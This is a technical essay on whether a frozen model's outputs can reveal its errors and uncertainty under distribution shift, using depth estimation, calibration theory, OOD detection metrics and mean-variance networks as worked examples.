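# Whether a frozen model's outputs reveal its errors and uncertainty on unfamiliar data

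## What would it mean for a model's outputs to reveal its own errors?

Uncertainty estimation is the branch of machine learning that tries to measure how wrong each prediction may be. The task is hardest after training ends. A neural network returns an answer for any input of the right format, even one that resembles nothing in its training data, and by the time people use the network, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) usually no longer change. A network with fixed weights is called a *frozen model*. People may query it or add parts around it, but they do not retrain it, and often they have only its outputs to judge it by.

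The running example is depth estimation from a single photograph, in which a network takes a colour image and predicts the distance to the surface shown at each pixel. Early depth networks did poorly outside their training surroundings, according to the survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Monocular Depth Estimation* (Hornauer, Holzbock and Belagiannis, 2023) reports an experiment with Monodepth2, a depth network trained on driving scenes from Germany (the KITTI dataset) and then run on computer-generated driving scenes (virtual KITTI). The average error rose from 9% of the true distance on the real scenes to 30.5% on the synthetic ones, and the share of pixels with a predicted depth within a factor of 1.25 of the truth fell from 91% to 51%. In one synthetic image, another network, MonoViT, misjudged the distance of a bus so badly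 that a car relying on the depth map would have failed to detect the bus.

Recent depth networks, trained on far larger and more varied collections of images, work much better in new places. But *Enhancing Generalization of Depth Estimation Foundation Model via Weakly-Supervised Adaptation with Regularization* (2025) found that even Depth Anything V2, one of the strongest, gets significantly worse when several kinds of image corruption occur together.

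### Shift, noise and ignorance

Data are *in-distribution* if they come from the same distribution as the training data, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) otherwise. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) distinguishes two kinds of shift. Under *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same. For example, a lorry twenty metres away is still twenty metres away in a computer-generated image. Under *semantic shift*, some inputs belong to classes the model never learned. A classifier trained on cats and dogs, for example, has no correct label for a picture of an airplane. A depth network has no classes, so the shift it usually faces is covariate. Most research on OOD detection, however, concerns semantic shift, as the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes.

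The border between familiar and unfamiliar data is vague in practice. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened an image classifier's test images step by step, and its accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. The experimenter has to choose the step at which the images count as out-of-distribution.

Many networks that predict quantities give two numbers for each answer, a *predicted mean* and a *predicted variance*, which together describe a normal distribution. A pixel with mean 5 metres and variance 1 has a standard deviation of 1 metre, so if the distribution is right the true depth lies between about 3 and 7 metres 95% of the time. Training usually minimises a loss of the form

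(y − μ)² / 2σ² + ½ log σ²

where y is the true value, μ the predicted mean and σ² the predicted variance. For a given error this loss is smallest when σ² equals the squared error. Training therefore pushes the variance towards the typical squared error on similar training inputs, and puts no direct constraint on what the variance does elsewhere.

A model's errors can come from two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from noise in the data, so more data of the same kind would not remove it. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of lecture notes, illustrates noise with repeated ruler measurements of a table, each slightly off. Its example of missing knowledge is a classifier trained on a hundred dogs and one cat, which would improve with more cat pictures.

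The standard way to separate the two needs an *ensemble*, several models trained separately on the same task. The law of total variance then gives

Var(y) = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' means.

Suppose three depth models look at one pixel and predict means of 4, 5 and 6 metres, each with variance 1. The average variance is 1, and that is the noise term. The means average 5 and deviate from it by −1, 0 and 1, so their variance is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3, and that is the disagreement, which serves as the epistemic term. The total is 5/3, a standard deviation of 1.29 metres where each model alone stated 1. (Statisticians who treat the three models as a sample from many possible ones would divide by two and put the disagreement at 1.)

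For a single numerical output this split is exact, but *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) cautions that variances alone are an incomplete summary. If half the models place a pixel on a lamp post 4 metres away and half on a wall at 20 metres, the combined mean is 12 metres, which no model predicted. The law also does not capture errors that all the models share. If three models all predict 5 metres and the true distance is 12, their disagreement is still zero.

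A single frozen model gives only one mean, so the disagreement term, which is a variance across means, can't be computed. Estimating epistemic uncertainty from the model's outputs would require something else in those outputs to substitute for that term.

Not everyone defines epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between models, either. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, list seven schools of thought with conflicting principles and illustrate the conflict with a learner that has narrowed its options to two models, one giving an event probability 0 and the other probability 1. The usual measure for class probabilities, set out in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), uses entropy instead of variance. It defines epistemic uncertainty as the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions.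 In this example, the averaged prediction is 50/50, which has an entropy of one bit, and each model's own prediction has zero entropy, so epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum. Another school counts how many models remain plausible, and because only two do, epistemic uncertainty by that measure is close to its minimum. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) concludes that the two terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are too few for all the quantities researchers have in mind.

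### Unfamiliarity, error and ignorance

The question whether a model's outputs reveal its mistakes runs together three targets:

- Does this photograph come from another distribution than the training photographs?
- How large is the error in the predicted depth?
- How much of the uncertainty is ignorance that more data could cure?

An unfamiliar input, a lack of knowledge and a bad answer often occur together, because a model may lack the knowledge to answer an unfamiliar input well. But any one of them can occur without the others.

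A model can be right on unfamiliar inputs and wrong on familiar ones. Many of the images that Guérin and colleagues brightened still received the correct label, and some unaltered images did not. Guérin and colleagues also tested how much a perfect OOD detector would improve safety. They knew which dataset each image came from, so they could simulate the detector, and they did this for 27 OOD datasets and two network architectures. Even when the OOD images showed entirely new classes, so that every prediction on them was wrong, the detector missed more than 7% of all errors in over half of the runs, because the models also made mistakes on familiar images. Under covariate shift, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct predictions.

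Noisy data can cause large errors that don't come from ignorance. For example, a training set might thoroughly cover a foggy stretch of street where pixels that look identical have true depths scattered by 3 metres. The best possible network will typically be off by about 3 metres there, and more footage of the same kind would not help. Ignorance also doesn't always lead to error. The three models that predicted 4, 5 and 6 metres disagree, but their average is exactly right if the true depth is 5.

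Unfamiliarity and ignorance can occur separately. Valdenegro-Toro's lone cat comes from the training distribution, but the model is still ignorant about cats. Li and colleagues similarly distinguish OOD inputs from anomalies, which may just be rare members of the training distribution. Conversely, images from a camera in a new city may be recognisably different, yet the old rule may handle them perfectly well, so extra training data from that city would change nothing.

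The three targets also differ in how well anyone can check them. An image's source dataset determines whether it counts as unfamiliar, and a laser scanner can measure the true depth. Epistemic uncertainty, as Valdenegro-Toro points out, has no ground-truth labels. Researchers therefore often grade estimates of it by how well they pick out OOD inputs, as Hornauer and colleagues do explicitly. This is a reasonable substitute, but a high score shows only that an estimate tracks unfamiliarity, and we need a further assumption to conclude that it tracks ignorance.

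### Three levels of access

How much an estimator can find out depends on what it receives. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, sort estimators of a model's error into a hierarchy. An *output-only* estimator receives nothing but the model's prediction: a rule that raises an alarm whenever the predicted variance exceeds some limit is of this type. An *input-aware* estimator receives the photograph as well. A *feature-aware* estimator also receives a representation of the photograph, for instance the internal features that the frozen network computes on the way to its answer. (Gollakota and colleagues call the lowest and highest levels "prediction-only" and "representation-aware".)

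The levels partly overlap. An input-aware estimator with enough computing power could recompute the frozen network's internal features from the photograph, so receiving them directly helps less as the estimator grows. An output-only estimator cannot do this. If a German street and a synthetic one yield the same depth map with the same variances, it must treat them alike. Features from outside the frozen network, such as those from a second model or a human expert, may add information that the photograph does not contain.

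### Measures of success

The most common score for OOD detection is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a detector gives a random OOD input a higher score than a random in-distribution one. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) points out that the same calculation measures error detection if inputs are labeled right or wrong instead of familiar or unfamiliar, so an AUROC is hard to interpret without knowing which labels were used.

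AUROC values can fall below 0.5. Hornauer and colleagues trained a version of Monodepth2 to output a variance and used each image's average variance as its OOD score. The AUROC for telling virtual KITTI from KITTI was 0.26, meaning that the synthetic image had the smaller variance in about three pairs out of four. Reversing the score raises the AUROC to 0.74, so the variances did carry information about the shift. But when the same architecture was trained on indoor scenes and tested on outdoor ones, the original score had an AUROC of 0.77, which reversal would have lowered to 0.23. Without examples of the shift, nobody can tell whether to reverse the score, so the outputs can contain information that nobody can use.

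A second measure, the *false-positive rate at 95% detection* (FPR95), describes a single point on the curve. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) defines it as the share of familiar inputs that are wrongly flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Other papers, including *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (2019), swap the roles and report the share of unfamiliar inputs that are accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones. Hornauer and colleagues also treat familiar images as the positive class, and their FPR95 for the variance score on virtual KITTI was 98.67%, so nearly every synthetic image passed as familiar.

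*Interval coverage* is the share of true values that fall inside the predicted intervals. It tests calibration, the agreement between stated uncertainty and observed error. Coverage should be 95% for 95% intervals. Suppose a network achieves this on KITTI, but on virtual KITTI its errors are four times as large, as Monodepth2's root-mean-square error was, while its predicted variances stay the same. If the errors are normally distributed, coverage drops to about 38%. A network can also cover 95% of the true depths by giving every pixel the same wide interval, but those intervals don't help identify which pixels are wrong.

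*Rank correlation* measures whether uncertainty tends to be higher where error is larger. It compares the order of pixels or images by stated uncertainty with their order by actual error. A value of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Multiplying every uncertainty by ten leaves the rank correlation and the AUROC unchanged, even though it makes the intervals absurdly wide. A good correlation on familiar data also doesn't show that the correlation will hold on unfamiliar data. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models* (2025) shows an indoor scene in which the uncertainty of a fine-tuned Depth Anything V2 is high where its errors are large. This is encouraging evidence that the uncertainty can rank errors within a benchmark, but it doesn't show that the uncertainty can identify a new place as unfamiliar.

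None of these numbers measures how useful an alarm would be. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes that AUROC does not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are, and *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) criticises the standard metrics for taking so little account of the choice of threshold. Both factors strongly affect the share of alarms that are correct. Suppose a detector catches 80% of unfamiliar photographs and raises a false alarm on 20% of familiar ones. If the scores for both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, its AUROC is about 0.88, which looks respectable. But if only 1% of 10,000 photographs are unfamiliar, the detector catches 80 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and flags 1,980 of the 9,900 familiar ones, so only 80 of its 2,060 alarms, or about 4%, are correct.

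This problem tends to be hard to see in test sets because they contain so many unfamiliar inputs. Hornauer and colleagues used 300 OOD images and 652 familiar ones, deliberately including fewer OOD images because such inputs are rare in the real world. On that test set, 65% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. For half of its alarms to be correct when 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to about 0.8% without it missing any more unfamiliar inputs. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) recommends the area under the precision-recall curve when one class is much rarer than the other. That measure does depend on the share of unfamiliar inputs, but it reflects their share in the test set, which may be very different from their share in deployment.

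### The dispute

Two papers from 2025 disagree about what a trained model can reveal about its own errors on unfamiliar data. In *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks*, Bramlage and Curio (2025) argue that a frozen network's outputs contain usable information about its errors, and that an *auxiliary network*, a second network trained to estimate those errors, can extract this information and apply it to unfamiliar data. They add that such an estimate may indicate when the model is wrong "but not necessarily by how much". Li and colleagues argue that out-of-distribution detectors built on supervised models measure the wrong thing. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs learns whatever features separate the two, and if an airplane shares some of those features, the classifier may label it a cat or a dog with full confidence. The classifier's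 uncertainty about which known label fits therefore doesn't show whether any of them fits, and in their view no adjustment to the detector's score can fix this.

The two positions conflict only in part. Bramlage and Curio work with regression, mainly depth maps, and study error as well as unfamiliarity, while Li and colleagues work with classifiers and mostly with semantic shift. They disagree about OOD detection, where Bramlage and Curio report success with a signal that Li and colleagues' argument gives no reason to expect.

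## How much can any reading of the outputs reveal in principle?

Two inputs with the same output form a *collision*, and no score computed only from outputs can tell them apart. A network that reduces a million-pixel photograph to one or two numbers necessarily gives a great many photographs nearly the same output. Detection depends on how often unfamiliar inputs produce outputs like those of familiar ones.

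### The data-processing bound

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest gap between their probabilities for any one event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. Suppose a depth network's average predicted depth is near, medium or far with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% on familiar photographs, and 20%, 30% and 50% on unfamiliar ones. The probability of "far" differs by 30 percentage points, and no event has a larger gap, so the distance is 0.3.

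Any yes-or-no detector amounts to choosing such an event and flagging the inputs that fall in it. Its *balanced accuracy* is the average of two shares, the unfamiliar inputs that it catches and the familiar ones that it lets through. The best achievable value is

(1 + total variation distance) / 2.

In the example this is 0.65: flagging "far" catches 50% of the unfamiliar photographs and passes 80% of the familiar ones.

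Anyone who holds the input and the frozen model can compute the output, so every detector that works on outputs is also available to someone who sees the inputs. The reverse doesn't hold. It follows that

distance between output distributions ≤ distance between input distributions.

This is a case of the *data-processing inequality*, by which computation can destroy a difference between two distributions but can't create one. The bound covers predicted means, variances, class probabilities and whole depth maps, along with anything a second network computes from them.

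### A model that ignores what changed

A model with two inputs shows how bad the loss can be. The true rule is y = x1 + 3·x2, but in the training data x1 is spread evenly between 0 and 10, and x2 is always 0. The model learns f = x1, which fits the training data perfectly.

Now let x2 equal 2 in the test data while x1 behaves as before. The true value is x1 + 6 but the model predicts x1, so every prediction is off by 6. The outputs are still spread evenly between 0 and 10, so the total variation distance between the old and new outputs is zero, the best balanced accuracy is 0.5, and every output-only score has an AUROC of 0.5. Collecting a thousand outputs wouldn't help, and neither would a predicted variance that also depended only on x1. Checking x2 would separate the two datasets completely.

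Ordinary training can produce the coefficient of zero. When gradient descent trains a linear model, the update to the coefficient of x2 is proportional to x2, which is 0 in every training example. The coefficient therefore stays at its starting value unless weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pulls it towards zero. If a starting value of 0.5 had survived, the outputs at x2 = 2 would run from 1 to 11, at a distance of 0.1 from the training outputs. The shift would then be faintly detectable, but only because of how the coefficient was initialised.

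Shifting x1 has the opposite effect. Keep x2 at 0 and let x1 run from 5 to 15. Half of the outputs now exceed 10, which never happened in training, so the distance is 0.5 and the best balanced accuracy 0.75. But the model's predictions are all correct. Of these two shifts, the outputs reveal the harmless one and hide the ruinous one. (If the true rule bent above x1 = 10, the visible shift would do harm too.)

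Therefore, no general theorem can show that outputs are uninformative. If f is invertible, so that each output comes from exactly one input, the two sides of the data-processing bound are equal and the outputs keep all the information about the shift. But f doesn't have to be invertible. It is enough that inputs with the same output have the same *likelihood ratio*, meaning that the shift made them all more or less common by the same factor. For example, the model f = x1 discards x2, but it loses no information about the shift when only x1 shifts.

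### How much do trained classifiers discard?

Real classifiers may often resemble the model that ignores x2. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, consider training sets whose images all share one look, such as microscope slides of colon tissue. The look distinguishes slides from the rest of the visual world, but it is the same for every class, so it doesn't help the classifier choose between them. Their theorem treats training as a search for an internal representation z that minimises

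I(x; z) − β · I(z; y),

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another, and β sets how much predicting the label y counts against keeping z simple. Dropping the shared look leaves the second term unchanged and makes the first smaller. A representation that minimises the whole expression, while keeping everything relevant to the label, therefore contains no information about the look at all.

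To test this, Yang and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, and trained it further on colon slides. They then used the classifier's largest class probability to detect images from eight unrelated datasets. Catching 95% of these foreign images meant also flagging 53.0% of the colon slides. A detector based on the features of DINOv2, a network pretrained on a wide range of images, caught the same share while flagging 0.0% of the slides, so the foreign images were very easy to tell apart from the slides. The 53.0% is an average, and the false-positive rate varied widely between datasets. It was 3.3% for chest X-rays, 38.2% for handwritten digits and 96.1% for pictures of textures.

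These results are consistent with the theorem but don't confirm that the information is gone. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the information directly and that a detector can make poor use of information that is present. This seems to have happened here, because a different score, based on distances in the same classifier's internal features, had a false-positive rate of 12.5%. The network's internal features therefore still contained much of the difference.

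A follow-up by largely the same team, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, helps explain how the probabilities lose it. In six of their eight classifiers, the features varied along roughly as many directions as there were classes. The colon classifier effectively used about 5 of 2,048. They then bound how far the distribution of a probability-based score can move under a shift:

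movement of the scores ≤ ‖W‖·ε + L·η·τ.

Here ε is the change along the class directions, ‖W‖ is the strength of the final layer, τ is the typical size of the features in all other directions, η is the final layer's sensitivity to those directions, and L is a constant no greater than 2. If the shift causes little change along the class directions and the final layer barely responds to the others, the scores can't move much. If ε is large, the bound allows a clear signal, which may be why X-rays were easy to detect and textures were not. In the directions that the final layer barely responds to, unfamiliar images still had larger features than familiar ones in 38 of 40 runs.

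Collapse of this kind can't be the only reason that probabilities fail. A rock classifier kept an effective 308 directions for five classes, because photographs within one class varied so much. Its probabilities should therefore have been more reliable. But in the 2025 experiments, the largest-probability score had a false-positive rate of 71.8% for rocks, which was worse than for colon slides. One possible reason is that rock classifiers' largest probabilities are also low for familiar rocks; the classifier from 2026 was right only 67% of the time.

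### Information that nobody can decode

Even when a shift changes the outputs, detecting it requires knowing what to look for. The table shows this for the small model f = x1 by comparing three scores on four shifts. One score uses full knowledge of the shift, one treats larger outputs as more suspicious, and one measures how far an output lies outside the training range of 0 to 10.

| Shifted inputs | Distance between outputs | AUROC if the shift is known | AUROC, larger is suspicious | AUROC, outside the training range |
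|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 from 5 to 15 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| x1 from −5 to 5 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| x1 from 4 to 6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x2 = 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The outputs in the first two rows are equally informative, but a score that treats large values as a sign of unfamiliar data is excellent in one row and worse than guessing in the other, as the depth network's variance was with its AUROC of 0.26. The range score works in both directions, but its AUROC is lower. It fails completely in the third row because none of the outputs leaves the training range, even though they have changed more than in any other row.

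*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that every detector has blind spots of this sort. If a score reduces an input to one number that doesn't identify the input exactly, it will always do no better than guessing on some shifted distributions. This is true even of scores computed from the input itself. One can construct such a distribution by keeping the distribution of scores fixed and moving probability between inputs that share a score. For example, if ten kinds of photograph all score 3, one kind can be given the probability of all ten.

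Zhang and colleagues conclude that a detector needs a stated family of shifts. If the shift is known exactly, the likelihood ratio is the best score, and it produces the third column of the table. It can still make mistakes when the familiar and unfamiliar distributions overlap. For instance, an output of 7 is equally likely whether x1 runs from 0 to 10 or from 5 to 15.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) examines what can be learned from familiar examples alone. It begins with a favourable case in which familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, so a perfect detector exists. The paper shows that even then, no algorithm is guaranteed to come close to that detector, however many familiar examples it can request, because any finite sample fits infinitely many ways of dividing the space into familiar and unfamiliar regions.

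Further assumptions can make reliable detection possible. If every unfamiliar point lies more than a known distance τ from every familiar one, a detector can accept whatever lies within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar point, and its false alarms become rarer as training examples accumulate. Garov and Chaudhuri obtain similar guarantees when familiar and unfamiliar points don't overlap and the density of one group changes smoothly. They suggest that practical detectors may work because real data and benchmarks have such properties.

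An output-only detector needs these properties to hold for the outputs. Even if unfamiliar photographs lie far from all familiar ones, the model may predict similar depths for both, as it did for the inputs with x2 = 2. Whether the outputs are safely separated therefore depends on the model as well as the data.

### When can an estimator beat the model's own estimate?

For yes-or-no labels, Gollakota and colleagues found an exact link between calibration and predicting the size of an error. Their model assigns each input x a probability p that its label y is 1. This probability also provides an estimate of the model's loss. If the label really were 1 with probability p, the expected squared loss would be p(1 − p). At p = 0.8, the loss would be 0.04 in four cases out of five and 0.64 in the fifth, for an average of 0.16. They call p(1 − p) the *self-entropy predictor*. They define the *advantage*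 of any other loss predictor as how much lower its mean squared error is than the self-entropy predictor's when predicting the actual loss.

Suppose a model predicts a 0.8 probability of label 1 for everyone in two equally large groups, and the label is 1 for everyone in the first group and for 60% of the second. Overall, 80% of the labels are 1, so the model is perfectly calibrated. Its expected squared losses are 0.04 in the first group and 0.28 in the second, which average 0.16. An estimator that uses only the 0.8 prediction can do no better than the model's own loss estimate of 0.16. An estimator that can also distinguish the groups can predict 0.04 and 0.28. Each is 0.12 away from the model's estimate, so the estimator's advantage in mean squared error is 0.12² = 0.0144.

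The model in this example is calibrated but not *multicalibrated*. Multicalibration requires the stated probabilities to match observed frequencies within subgroups as well as overall. Formally, each test is a function c of the available information, and the multicalibration error is the largest absolute value of

E[(y − p) · c]

over a chosen class of tests, where E is the average over the data. If every c depends only on p, this is ordinary calibration. If c may also depend on the input or on internal features, the tests can pick out subgroups.

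The main theorem of Gollakota and colleagues states that

½ · (largest advantage in F) ≤ multicalibration error ≤ √(largest advantage in F′).

F is any class of loss predictors, and F′ extends it by blending each member with the model's own estimate. Each member of F also defines a test, which is the difference between its prediction and the model's own estimate, multiplied by a factor that depends only on p. In the two-group example, if F contains only the predictor that predicts 0.04 and 0.28, the three quantities are 0.0072, 0.0144 and 0.12.

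The proof rests on one identity. Write H(p) for the model's own estimate and H′(p) for its slope. For squared loss, and for any other loss that rewards honest probabilities, the estimate misses the actual loss by exactly

loss − H(p) = (y − p) · H′(p).

The right-hand side is the model's miscalibration, scaled by a factor that depends only on p. If another predictor corrects H(p) by δ, expanding the squares shows that its advantage is at most 2·E[δ·(y − p)·H′(p)]. For an advantage of α, the multicalibration error weighted by δ·H′(p) must therefore be at least α/2, which gives the left-hand inequality. Conversely, if some correction δ between −1 and 1 has E[δ·(y − p)·H′(p)] = b, then adding b·δ to the model's estimate reduces the squared error by at least b².

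An estimator that sees only a model's outputs can predict the model's losses better than the model's own estimate only where the model is miscalibrated. One that also sees the inputs can do so only where the model is not multicalibrated. If a trained second network predicts the first one's losses better than the first one's own estimate does, the first network has a correctable flaw.

The scaling factor can hide errors in a model's probabilities. For squared loss, H′(p) = 1 − 2p, which is zero at p = 0.5. A model that outputs 0.5 for every input has a squared loss of 0.25 whatever the labels are. It therefore predicts its own loss perfectly even when its probabilities are badly wrong, as they are if every label is 1.

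Gollakota and colleagues tested the link on two tabular datasets, on credit-card defaults and a bank's marketing calls. They trained six kinds of model, then four kinds of input-aware loss predictor for each, and measured multicalibration by the worst calibration error among 13 or 15 subgroups defined by features such as occupation and education. The loss predictors' advantage grew with that error. For naive Bayes models, support vector machines and decision trees, the advantage was also larger in the subgroups with worse calibration. For logistic regression, random forests and small neural networks, which had good overall calibration, the advantage was negligible even within subgroups. These results agree with the theorem, although the tests involved only yes-or-no labels and no shift in the data.

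Correcting miscalibration doesn't necessarily help to find the errors, either. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) studies classifiers that abstain when their confidence is low. Ideally, such a classifier would accept every correct answer before any wrong one. Rabanser and Papernot bound the shortfall from this ideal by a sum of terms, one of which measures ranking errors. Most recalibration is monotone, so it leaves the order of the inputs unchanged. For example, it might turn 0.9 into 0.7 and 0.8 into 0.65. In their experiments, temperature scaling, the most common method, improved calibration but not the ranking. Estimators that used richer features did improve the ranking.

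### The regression counterpart

Gollakota and colleagues work with yes-or-no labels, but a depth network predicts a mean μ and a variance σ². We derived the extension to that case ourselves.

Let R = (y − μ)² be the squared error, and let m(μ, σ²) be the average of R over all inputs that share the output (μ, σ²). For any output-only estimator g,

E[(R − g)²] = E[(R − m)²] + E[(m − g)²].

The cross term is zero because R − m averages zero within each group of colliding inputs. The first term does not depend on g, and the second is smallest when g = m. The best output-only estimate of squared error is therefore the average squared error given the mean and the variance. The model's own estimate is σ², so an output-only estimator can improve on it by at most E[(m − σ²)²]. This is zero exactly when the variance is calibrated, so that, for example, inputs with a predicted variance of 4 and any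 given mean have an average squared error of 4.

An estimator that uses the input x can try to predict r(x), the expected squared error on that input. It can improve on an estimator that uses only the output by at most E[(r − m)²], where m is the mean of r over inputs that produce the same output. This bound is the average variance of r among such inputs.

Suppose a depth network outputs a mean of 10 metres and a variance of 4 for photographs of both dry and wet streets. The two are equally common, and the expected squared error is 1 on dry streets and 7 on wet ones. The average is 4, so the stated variance is calibrated, and no estimator that uses only the outputs can predict the squared error better. An estimator that also knows whether the street is wet can predict 1 or 7 accordingly, which reduces the mean squared error of these predictions by 3² = 9.

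When the rainy season comes, all the photographs show wet streets. The outputs are still (10, 4) for every photograph, so they don't reveal the shift. The estimate that was previously the best possible from the outputs alone is still 4, but the true average is now 7.

### Grouping loss

Classification researchers have a name for this hidden variation. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, study the *grouping loss*, which for squared error is the variance of the true probabilities among inputs that receive the same score. It is one of three parts of a classifier's expected loss:

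expected loss = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss.

In their example, a calibrated classifier assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to everyone in a group. Everyone in one subgroup might have cancer, while only 20% of another subgroup does. If the subgroups are equally large, the calibration loss is zero, the grouping loss is 0.4² = 0.16 and the irreducible loss is 0.08. They add up to 0.24, which equals the squared loss estimated from the classifier's output, 0.6 × 0.4.

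Grouping loss limits how much an estimator can gain by also using the input. By the identity from the proof above, the variance of the expected loss among inputs with score p equals H′(p)² times the variance of their true probabilities. At p = 0.6 this variance is 0.04 × 0.16 = 0.0064, which is the most an estimator could gain from knowing the subgroups. It is small because 0.6 is close to the blind spot at 0.5, where H′ is zero.

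True probabilities are unknown, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on grouping loss. They take inputs with similar scores, use a decision tree to split them according to the network's internal features, and compare how often the network is right in each part. They tested 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet and found little or no grouping loss on the standard ImageNet test images. On paintings, toys, tattoos and origami of the same objects, most of the networks had substantial grouping loss. They also detected grouping loss in a language model that sorted questions by topic, but only on topics absent from its training.

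Recalibration did not remove the grouping loss. After recalibration, one image classifier's accuracy matched its confidence on average at each confidence level, but the classifier was strongly overconfident in one part of its feature space and underconfident in another. The estimates of grouping loss are lower bounds, so a value near zero on familiar data doesn't prove that the loss there is zero. The comparison with unfamiliar data still shows that easy and hard inputs getting the same score can be a serious problem on shifted data, even when the effect is barely measurable on familiar data.

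Perez-Lebel and colleagues used correct labels for the shifted images to find the overconfident regions. The model's internal features contained information about which answers to trust, but the method needed labeled examples from the shifted data to extract it.

### A guarantee for one distribution

Every average in Gollakota and colleagues' theorem and its regression counterpart is over a single fixed distribution. A model that passes every multicalibration test on its training distribution may fail on another.

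The model f = x1 is an extreme case. It makes no errors on its training data, so it passes any calibration test there, and no estimate of its error can improve on zero. When x2 becomes 2, every squared error is 36. On an equal mixture of old and new data, the best estimate from the outputs alone would be 18 for every input, while an estimator that uses the inputs could correctly estimate 0 or 36 each time. But it could learn the value 36 only from labelled examples with x2 = 2. Unlabelled examples would show that x2 had changed, but not that its true coefficient is 3. If the coefficient were 0, the same inputs would produce no error.

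An auxiliary network that learns to estimate errors from outputs has the same problem. If its probe set comes from the training distribution, it can at best learn the average error for each output on that distribution. Its estimates remain correct if a shift changes only how often each output occurs, but they go wrong if the shift changes which inputs produce an output, as when the dry streets disappeared, or changes the errors on those inputs. Bramlage and Curio's reported success on unfamiliar depth images is therefore compatible with the theory, but the theory gives no reason to expect similar success on a new kind of shift.

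## Does a predicted variance rise where the model is wrong?

A predicted variance is the model's own estimate of its squared error. The model learns this estimate from one distribution, so it is not guaranteed to be accurate on another. The variance could still rise on the unfamiliar inputs where errors are large, depending on how training shapes it at familiar inputs and how the network extrapolates from them.

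### The variance that minimises the loss

Nix and Weigend introduced the usual method in *Estimating the Mean and Variance of the Target Probability Distribution* (1994). Their *mean-variance network* treats each label y as a draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², both of which depend on the input x. Training looks for the weights that make the observed labels most probable, which is the same as minimising the negative logarithm of the normal density:

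(y − μ)² / 2σ² + ½ log σ² + ½ log 2π.

The last term is constant, and dropping it leaves the loss given earlier.

Now hold x and the predicted mean fixed, and let R be the average squared distance between μ and the labels that occur with x. The average loss at x is R/2σ² + ½ log σ², and its derivative with respect to σ² is

(σ² − R) / 2σ⁴.

This is negative when σ² is smaller than R and positive when σ² is larger, so the only minimum is at σ² = R. The distance y − μ has two parts, the noise in the label and the gap between the true mean and the predicted one. The noise averages zero, so the cross term vanishes when the sum is squared, and

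best variance = noise variance + (true mean − predicted mean)².

True depths on the foggy street have a standard deviation of 3 metres, so a network that predicts the correct mean should predict a variance of 9. If its mean is 4 metres too high, the best variance to predict is 9 + 16 = 25, a standard deviation of 5 metres.

The formula shows that this output includes the model's own bias as well as label noise, although many papers call it aleatoric uncertainty. If the labels contain no noise, the output is all bias. NVIDIA's *Uncertainty Quantification*, the documentation of a software library for physical simulation, gives the example of simulated airflow. Running the same simulation twice produces the same result, so a variance learned from such data shows where the network fails to reproduce the simulator. A well-trained variance should therefore rise wherever the model is wrong on its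 training distribution, whatever the cause.

The loss also penalises understating the variance far more than overstating it. A predicted variance 100 times too small adds 47 to the average loss at x, compared with 1.8 for one 100 times too large. This pushes networks towards predicting larger variances, but only at inputs for which training supplies labels.

### Overfitting and neglect

The derivation assumes that errors on the training data resemble errors on new data. A large network can break this assumption by memorising its training labels. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) describe how this affects the variance in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*. Once the network fits every training point exactly, R is zero and the derivative above becomes 1/(2σ²). This is always positive, so every training step lowers the variance, and the derivative grows as the variance shrinks. A depth network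 that is off by 10 centimetres on its training photographs and by 1 metre on new ones will predict an error of about 10 centimetres for both.

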